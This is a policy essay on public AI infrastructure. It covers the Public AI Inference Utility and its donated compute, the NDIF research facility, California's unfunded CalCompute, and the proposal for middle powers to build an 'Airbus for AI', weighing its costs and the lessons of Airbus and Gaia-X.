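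Several firms were still competing in 2026. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) counts three major providers of AI models to businesses in April, and the best Chinese open-weight models were only a few months behind the leading closed ones. Goldstein and Salib explain that followers can keep up because each gain in a model's ability takes a much larger increase in computing power, while training methods grow steadily more efficient. Building the best model is therefore very expensive, but matching it six months later costs a fraction as much.

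They also think users' data has lost much of its importance. Labs now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems in a virtual environment and learns from the answers that prove correct. Engineers build those environments, so having more users is less of an advantage. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses a mathematical model to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares how strongly use of an AI model generates valuable new data with how quickly that data goes out of date. If the first effect is strong enough relative to the second, the leader's advantage reinforces itself and the industry tends towards natural monopoly. So far, the market has behaved more as Goldstein and Salib describe. By the brief's own figures, ChatGPT had about 80% of the consumer chatbot market in July 2025, yet labs with far fewer users continued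 to produce comparable models.

Their essay deliberately excludes the markets for chips and cloud computing, which matters for a utility because clusters would make up most of its asset base. Even so, competition among model developers is enough to undermine the pricing plan, since customers who dislike the utility's price can buy a different model.

The natural-monopoly premise therefore doesn't fit the 2026 market. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) even uses the electricity grid to illustrate a competitive future, in which several providers sell at close to commodity prices. Goldstein and Salib would also oppose utility-style price controls on the existing labs, because innovation is funded in the hope of profit. This objection is weaker against a public utility that competes with OpenAI, because OpenAI could still set its own prices.

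Other reasons for regulation remain. A company that supplies models and also sells its own applications can give rival applications worse terms. *The Inference Bottleneck* models this danger, although with one dominant supplier instead of three. Korinek and Vipra suggest a rule against discriminating between customers, as in other essential industries. A government could adopt that rule without owning any chips. If it also wants universal access, it should justify the subsidy on that basis and expect to pay for it from taxes, because it won't have captive customers to charge for it.

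### The utility that already exists

Tan also helped build the Public AI Inference Utility, which Public AI, the nonprofit sister project of the network, opened on 2 September 2025. Its parent organisation is Metagov, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Public AI Inference Utility*, which listed the project as active in March 2026. The Utility does not train models. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) explains that public laboratories can build good models but often can't serve them reliably, because national supercomputing centres are not set up to answer the public's questions around the clock.

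The Utility's first major model was Apertus, from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Apertus is multilingual and fully open, with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, at launch the telecoms company Swisscom offered the model to its business customers in Switzerland, while the Utility served people abroad.

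People send questions to the Utility through a chat page, and developers' programs send them through the API. A firewall and a login service check who is asking, and a safety filter blocks prohibited topics. A router then sends the request to one of the clusters that partners have contributed, whatever country it is in, and software called vLLM runs the model and returns the answer. Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues add in *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel* that the smaller Apertus runs on Intel's server processors, while the larger one needs specialised GPU chips.

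For the first month, Public AI allocated more than 115,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to roughly 160 chips running continuously, on 20 clusters in at least five countries. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* names the leading partners as Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud companies Exoscale and Cudo Compute, AI Singapore, the Swiss supercomputing centre and Australia's National Computational Infrastructure. Germany's Jülich Supercomputing Centre also took part, so the donors included both companies and public institutions.

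*Behind the scenes* (2026), Public AI's account of working with AWS, has the best cost figures. AWS was to provide about $124,000 in credits over three months for three groups of eight GPUs in Zurich. The team aimed to serve about 2,500 people at once, which it understood to be half of Meta's peak at the launch of Llama 3. The credits lasted much longer than the team had projected, partly because the software handled requests in batches and kept the GPUs 70–80% busy. After November 2025, the service added Intel-backed AWS machines, which now also host smaller public models, including EuroLLM and Spain's ALIA.

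At the planned rate, the Zurich machines would cost about $500,000 a year, excluding staff and the other clusters. Credits may not reflect what AWS would charge a paying customer. Even so, a government could easily afford it. Serving an existing model to a few thousand people costs far less than a large national cluster, which might cost hundreds of millions.

Use is harder to judge. Public AI reported more than 15,000 users and 300 developers in the first week. In 2026, Jourdan and colleagues wrote that the service had "thousands of active users daily" and had handled thousands at once at its peak. Three of the four authors work for AWS or Intel and the fourth is Tan, so their article is partly an advertisement. Neither it nor *Behind the scenes* gives the Utility's uptime in 2026, its total budget or the number of users who returned. A company that had built a system to answer tax questions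 in Zurich ran it on Apertus, and Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Swiss project, says in Public AI's *Become a Model Partner* that he was surprised how well it worked. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* reports that Apertus is also used outside the Utility, in a prototype called Alpha Chat from Current AI, where Tan is interim chief technology officer.

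Free access relied on donated chip time and what Public AI calls "advertising subsidies". The organisation hoped governments and institutions would eventually provide stable funding, and it was testing paid tiers, including one that people might earn by contributing data.

"Utility" describes what the project's founders would like it to become. It is not a utility in the regulated sense, because no commission sets its prices, it has no permitted return or legal duty to serve everyone, and its partners own the machines. For now it resembles a charity that distributes surplus food, in that it is useful to the people it reaches but depends on what others decide to give.

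### Who controls a service on donated machines

Public AI lists "public governance" among the Utility's features, explaining that the funding, choice of models and operating principles are "fully open". Openness lets people see decisions but not change them. The Utility also invites national communities to decide on the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers in their country. That comes closer to public control, though the invitation leaves out how a community would decide and who would settle disagreements.

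Reliance on private compute is another difficulty. *Rewiring Democracy Now*, an article on Bruce Schneier's website that draws on interviews with Schlag and Tan, contrasts the publicly controlled Swiss and Spanish projects with the Allen Institute for AI, which relies on Google and NVIDIA for compute. The Swiss project also relies partly on private compute. Public institutions made its model, Apertus, but many people abroad use it through Amazon's machines.

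Besides chips, AWS supplies the firewall, login, database and safety filter. Anyone can inspect Apertus and the chat page, but the safety filter, which helps decide which questions get an answer, is a commercial Amazon product. Keeping the servers in Zurich puts users' data under Swiss jurisdiction, but Amazon, as an American company, still has obligations under American law.

AWS can't alter Apertus for everyone else or stop others from hosting it. The Utility's open software and many clusters should also make it possible to leave any one donor. *Behind the scenes* offers some evidence that traffic can move quickly. When the Apertus team wanted to demonstrate the model at an AWS event, Public AI shifted most of the traffic to Zurich so that Amazon's engineers could show off their cluster. The episode also shows that a donor's publicity can influence where people's questions are sent.

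Amazon therefore has little power over the model but considerable power over whether the service continues. A public body could reduce that dependence fairly cheaply by paying for the machines under contract and keeping enough capacity in publicly owned centres to run a basic service if a donor left. Public control would also require a body that represents the public and can overrule the staff on which models to offer, what to filter and whether to carry advertising. Until these changes are made, the claim of public control is much stronger for Apertus than for the Utility.

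### A research facility and a Californian plan

The university-run National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) has firmer public funding, but it serves only researchers who study how models work and was never meant to give the public an assistant. Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* announced a $9 million grant from the US National Science Foundation, and by October 2025 the government had committed about $6.2 million of it, according to HigherGov. David Bau, who wrote the 2023 paper on public AI with Tan and Vincent, directs the project. *NNsight and NDIF* explains that researchers write an experiment on their own computers with a tool called NNsight, and NDIF runs it on a large model that many of them share. The computing comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, and in March 2026 NDIF was offering researchers free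 remote access.

CalCompute would be more fully publicly owned than either project. California's 2025 law calls for a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", with staff to run it and help people use it, and for the University of California to house it if possible, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. But the law supplied no money, and in May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, reported that the legislature had still not funded it. The coalition said the 14-member consortium that is to plan CalCompute could not form until the legislature did so. The consortium's plan is due by 1 January 2027. In August, the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* listed that deadline and showed that no report had been filed.

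## An "Airbus for AI" built by middle powers

The main proposal in *Airbus for AI* is for several middle powers to jointly build a company that trains frontier models and sells access to them. This would be a much larger project than the Inference Utility, which runs models that other people have trained, or CalCompute, which would serve a single state. The brief cites a 2024 article in *El País* that had already used the comparison with the European aircraft maker, calling for an "AIbus". Tan, Jackson, Berjon and Coyle suggested a first product and possible members, and added an appendix on where the comparison does not hold.

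### Too many small projects

Tan and colleagues think middle powers fall behind because each works alone. A government might spend $30 million on a public model or $500 million on a data centre. This is too little for it to compete with the leading American and Chinese labs, and neighbouring countries pay for much the same work. National laboratories have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, but hardly anyone uses their models because the laboratories move slowly, worry about copyright claims and have few people who can turn a model into a product.

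Backing private firms has its own problems. Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the French market in 2025. A firm that does well may be bought by a foreign company, as Finland's Silo AI was by the American chipmaker AMD after benefiting from Finnish and European public supercomputers.

The brief rates five ways for a country to get frontier AI.

| Route | Competitive with the frontier? | Public value? | Protects sovereignty? |
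|---|---|---|---|
| Import private models | Yes | No, firms capture most of it | No |
| Import open models | Partly, cheap but not the best | Yes | Partly, production stays abroad |
| Back national champions | Partly, some business customers | Partly, no public accountability | Partly, a foreign firm may buy them |
| Fund national laboratories | No, though the public sector uses them a little | Yes | Yes |
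| Fund research consortia | No, wrong incentives and little capital | Yes | Yes |

Importing open models is arguably the best option on these ratings, since it passes one test and fails none. The authors want an option that passes all three.

Their warning about private models soon proved justified. In June 2026, a US export-control order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). No one could have switched off a downloaded model this way, so the episode supports the case for open models as well as for a public company.

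### How the company would work

Each country would first choose a "national entity" with high-level political support and real ability in at least one part of AI production. The entity could be a private firm such as Mistral or Canada's Cohere, a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN, or a new partnership.

These entities would then form the Public AI Company. Together they would pre-train models, share compute and specialists, and agree on a brand and a product strategy, with "one API, not twenty".

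Each entity would post-train the shared model for local languages, culture and data, run inference in local data centres, and deal with citizens and politicians. In the Airbus analogy, these entities are the national airlines. Just as Iberia owns and flies the planes it buys from Airbus, a Spanish AI company would own and run its own version of the common model, perhaps as a regulated utility.

The airline comparison doesn't fit well with the single API. Airlines compete for passengers, but it is unclear whether a Nordic AI company could sell to Spanish customers, or who would be responsible for a fault in the shared model. The authors leave the legal structure open and expect it will probably have to be "something bespoke".

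They would start with existing open models, which are already good enough, instead of training a $2 billion one. A team of ten would spend three months and about 100,000 GPU-hours building a first product from them. The Inference Utility, which opened the next month with slightly more chip time, closely resembles this plan. Tan told the Financial Times, in *Should the public sector build its own AI?*, that he hoped Apertus would prove governments could build high-quality AI with fairly limited resources. The Utility has shown that computing centres in several countries can share the work of running a finished model. Training one together is harder, because the partners must agree on its design and commit far more money before anyone can use it.

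In an October 2025 article carried by the Taipei Times, Tan and Jacob Taylor, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued for a public-private lab that would pre-train a family of open-source base models and give them away. Participating laboratories, universities and firms could then move "up to 70 percent" of their pre-training money into post-training, distribution and practical uses.

Taylor and Tan do not explain the figure. Suppose each member now spends $30 million on pre-training, the brief's example for a whole public model. If each redirects 70% of that, it has $9 million left for the joint model. Four members, the number the brief recommends starting with, would have $36 million, only $6 million more than one of them spends now. All ten countries the brief names would have $90 million. To reach $2 billion, the company would need more than 220 members. Pooling can save members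 money or give them a much larger model, but at these budgets it can't do both. The article promises the saving and also calls on middle powers to close the gap with GPT-5, so governments or investors would have to supply a lot of new money.

### What governments did for Airbus

France, Germany and Britain began studying a wide-body airliner in 1965 and agreed two years later to pay the whole cost of developing it, according to Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off*. Airbus Industrie was founded in 1970. The countries divided the work, with final assembly in France, fuselages in Germany, wings in Britain and tail sections in Spain.

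Much of the public money came as "launch aid", loans on better terms than banks would offer, which Airbus repaid through a royalty on aircraft sales. The think tank American Compass (2023) estimates that this aid totaled more than $22 billion by 2018, in addition to grants and capital injections. Airbus made its first operating profit in 1990, twenty years after its launch.

That timetable would be very hard to copy for an AI model. An airliner can sell for decades, so royalties have time to repay the loan. If customers replace a $2 billion model after a year, it has to earn back the full amount in that year, or the remaining debt carries over to its successor.

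Tan and colleagues acknowledge that AI products change every few months, but they consider two other differences between AI and aircraft more important. In the 1960s, the customers for large aircraft were a few airlines and armed forces, many of them close to governments that could guarantee orders. AI has hundreds of millions of users, so they expect governments to help mainly by paying for compute, talent and models. A new AI company can also download a rival's open model, whereas nobody could copy a Boeing 707. This makes it cheaper to enter the market but harder to charge for the product.

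Governments may have more influence over demand than the brief suggests. Public authorities in the European Union buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, according to Brookings. Only a fraction of that could go to an AI company, but binding contracts from hospitals, tax offices and railways would give it income to borrow against, much as launch orders did for Airbus. The brief also recommends such advance commitments, despite the doubts it raises about demand.

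### Was Airbus worth the money?

Airbus was probably a good investment for Europe. In *European Industrial Policy* (1995), the economists Neven and Seabright simulated the industry and estimated that the governments would earn a comfortable return. Ten years later, in *National and European Champions*, Seabright thought events had confirmed the estimate.

However, most of the gain came from profits Boeing would otherwise have made. Aircraft buyers benefited only modestly, because the new manufacturer weakened McDonnell Douglas and each firm saved less from large-scale production. A finance ministry might be happy with that result, but it is a weaker precedent for a company meant to put public value before profit.

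Seabright also considers Airbus a special case. Aerospace has high fixed costs, unit costs that fall sharply as production rises, and products that differ less than those in many other advanced industries. Customers want to carry a given number of people a given distance, safely and with little fuel. Success therefore depends on focus and commitment, which a patient government can supply. Seabright lists most kinds of software among the industries unlike aerospace. Most software companies need to respond quickly to customers and surprises.

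By this test, pre-training is the part of AI most like building an aircraft. It is very expensive, and developers know broadly how to improve a model by spending more. Post-training and product design are more like ordinary software. The plan to pool pre-training and leave much of the later work to national entities is therefore sensible. A common product strategy that many governments would have to agree on is harder to defend.

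Even Airbus sometimes misjudged its market, as it did with the A380, its giant double-decker. Tan and colleagues cite Seabright's *The Hidden Costs of Political Sponsorship of Industrial Firms* (2011) on the plane's failure.

### From $150,000 to $500 billion

The brief prices the first product's 100,000 GPU-hours at about $150,000, or $1.50 an hour. At that rate, OpenEuroLLM's 10 million GPU-hours are worth about $15 million. The brief's figure of $2 billion for a leading model is about 133 times that amount.

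Two later estimates of what a frontier effort would cost differ widely. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, is fairly optimistic. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who had also commented on the Airbus brief. It adapts the brief's table of routes and adds a multinational partnership, which it rates best. In *The Moonshot* (2026), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, estimates that a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years.

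| What the money buys | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| First product of the Public AI Company | $150,000 |
| OpenEuroLLM's computing time, at the same hourly rate | $15 million |
| One leading model, according to the brief | $2 billion |
| One leading training run in 2028, according to Abecassis and colleagues | $6.6 billion |
| One leading computer cluster in 2028, according to Abecassis and colleagues | $20.6 billion |
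| A four-year frontier programme, according to Leicht | $500 billion |

Abecassis and colleagues think the computers that middle powers already have, are planning or could soon build are "likely" to be enough to produce frontier models in the next few years, but that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment. Their projections extrapolate from past trends and cover one training run or cluster at a time, though a leading lab may pay for several in a year. The projections also leave out the computers needed to serve the public.

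Leicht estimates the cost of a whole organisation. About three million of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips and the data centres to house them would cost $275–300 billion. Staff would cost $65 billion, because the project would have to match American pay without offering valuable shares. Another $80 billion would be spent to keep the support of voters and industries, for example through cheaper electricity. Most of the rest would go towards buying existing AI firms, renting computers until the new ones are ready, and energy. Leicht says he is no expert on chips and claims only to have the right order of magnitude.

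The gap remains large even for computers alone. On the blueprint's projections, building a leading cluster every year from 2025 to 2028 would cost about $40 billion, roughly a seventh of Leicht's figure. His estimate is the better guide to the cost of staying at the frontier because it allows for thousands of experiments, expensive post-training and the AI coding agents that now do much of a lab's work. The blueprint is more plausible as a plan for getting near the frontier, since Chinese labs have come within a few months of the leaders with much less money.

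The main disagreement is whether "near" is good enough. Leicht argues that a lab slightly behind the frontier solves the wrong problem. If the United States withholds its best models, a follower can no longer study and imitate them, and if it doesn't, importing them is cheaper than building a follower. This is too strict, because a hospital that loses its American supplier, as Anthropic's customers did in June, needs a dependable model more than the best one. Chinese open models could meet that need at very little cost, except where security rules or public opinion exclude them. A follower is therefore worth some public money, but probably closer to the cost of the brief's single model than to $500 billion.

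In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht said that each six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost of the full version, and that probably no treasury would willingly pay for its share. He prefers deals that trade access to American models for things the United States needs, such as chipmaking equipment and advanced manufacturing. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in putting frontier AI to good use.

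### Slow, wasteful and easily captured

Even a well-funded company could fail because of the way governments run it. Lockwood's *The national security case for public AI*, another response to the Vanderbilt group, argues that the public sector can't recreate on its own what the whole AI industry has built. Bad nationalisation would also politicise models and protect favoured firms, according to Tech Policy Press' *Is the age of purely private-sector AI coming to an end?*.

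Tan and colleagues acknowledge that similar projects have had serious problems. They describe Gaia-X, a European cloud project, and Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker that went bankrupt, as politically driven and commercially inefficient. They also cite ITER, the international fusion reactor, where changing political and financial commitments caused delays.

Gaia-X is the most useful comparison because it had a similar purpose. Brookings contrasts it with Airbus, which had its own balance sheet, launch customers and responsibility for delivering aircraft. Gaia-X had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one party was responsible for. Chatham House reports that most countries still depend almost entirely on American providers for cloud computing. The right lessons to draw are that such a project needs a product and managers free to make commercial decisions, and the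 Public AI Company would at least have both.

The authors also cite successful public projects. CERN and the European Space Agency kept the support of many governments through open governance, and the Human Genome Project coordinated laboratories across borders by sharing data. But none of them had to win customers from a commercial rival, and the brief's table lists proposals for a "CERN for AI" among the routes that can't compete. The position paper on open source also cites GPS, but that was an American military system, so it offers little guidance on how ten countries might agree.

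The proposed safeguards are more convincing. The company would start with two to four laboratories instead of twenty, which limits the loss if they can't work together. It would have no permanent national quotas, so work could move to whoever did it best. This departs from the Airbus model, but it may make the money harder to raise, because parliaments want jobs at home in return for their contributions.

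The company would also have milestones and a plan for an orderly shutdown if it failed. Seabright gives reason to doubt that governments would carry out the shutdown. He finds no rigorous evidence that politicians are worse than private executives at choosing projects, but they are much slower to close bad ones. Closing failures matters to an economy. In British manufacturing, half the growth in labour productivity between 1980 and 1992 came from better plants replacing worse ones.

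A shutdown rule could also deter customers. Governments' reluctance to abandon Airbus helped convince the market that it would last, but a ministry may hesitate to build its services on a model that could disappear after a missed target. Publishing the weights would help, since customers could keep running the last version elsewhere.

### Was 2025 the right moment?

Tan and colleagues thought middle powers had an opening in the market. They wrote that speculative capital for training frontier models had "begun to taper" and that most private companies were giving up pre-training.

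Their claim about capital proved wrong. American private investment in AI approached $286 billion in 2025, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by Brookings, and five American technology companies were on course to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. When Anthropic was preparing to go public, the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm* reported that investors were expected to value it at more than $1 trillion, and that AI companies needed the money from such offerings to build bigger models. Anthropic also told investors to expect revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the first quarter's, according to Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture*.

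The claim about pre-training was partly right. Elon Musk's xAI began renting computers to Anthropic, and Mistral expanded into hosting other companies' models, although it still trains its own. But Meta, Amazon and Moonshot all released large new models in 2026. The paper said firms were leaving because open models reduced profits and rivals could cheaply copy what a closed model had learned. A public company selling access to its models would face the same pressures, which also counts against the plan.

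Public money has arrived more slowly than Abecassis and colleagues hoped. They had counted on five "gigafactories", very large AI computing centres, by 2027, but the first are now unlikely to open before mid-2028. In February 2025, the European Union announced a goal of €20 billion for these centres. The tender that opened in July 2026 offered up to €10 billion of public money and sought at least €20 billion from private investors.

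### Who has taken up the plan

There is no public sign that any government or laboratory has adopted the Public AI Company. Computing centres and laboratories cooperate through the Inference Utility, but they have not merged their pre-training or agreed on a common commercial product.

The closest government project is the European Future AI Initiative, which seven countries launched in Paris on 2 December 2026 with the European Commission's support. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes a public-private laboratory with more than €1 billion in initial funding, due to start work in the second quarter of 2027. It would be open and non-profit, with 100 million GPU-hours a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a machine-written summary of a French news report.

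At the brief's hourly rate, that computing time is worth $150 million a year, ten times OpenEuroLLM's allocation. It equals about 11,400 chips running all year, compared with three million in Leicht's plan. The laboratory would share research costs between countries, as Tan and colleagues want. But it is meant to study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, and neither account mentions a common assistant or API. It looks more like the research consortia that the brief describes as uncompetitive than like Airbus. A new approach could still let Europe avoid competing on size, though Leicht thinks such efforts are unlikely to succeed.

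Japan has a project with a clearer commercial purpose. Noetra, which has 44 investors, is developing models for robots and factories. Brookings suggests that a few governments and companies could build a first joint project around Noetra, with promised orders from the start. The joint project would use industrial skills that Japan, South Korea and Europe already have, and avoid competing directly with ChatGPT.

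American pressure could discourage any of these countries from joining. Japan, South Korea and the European Union have all signed Pax Silica, a US-led agreement on AI supply chains. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling signatories that they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft was aimed at a Chinese-led organisation, and it is unclear whether Washington sent it, but the wording is broad enough to cover an Airbus for AI. Such a project would also need to buy most of its chips from American companies.
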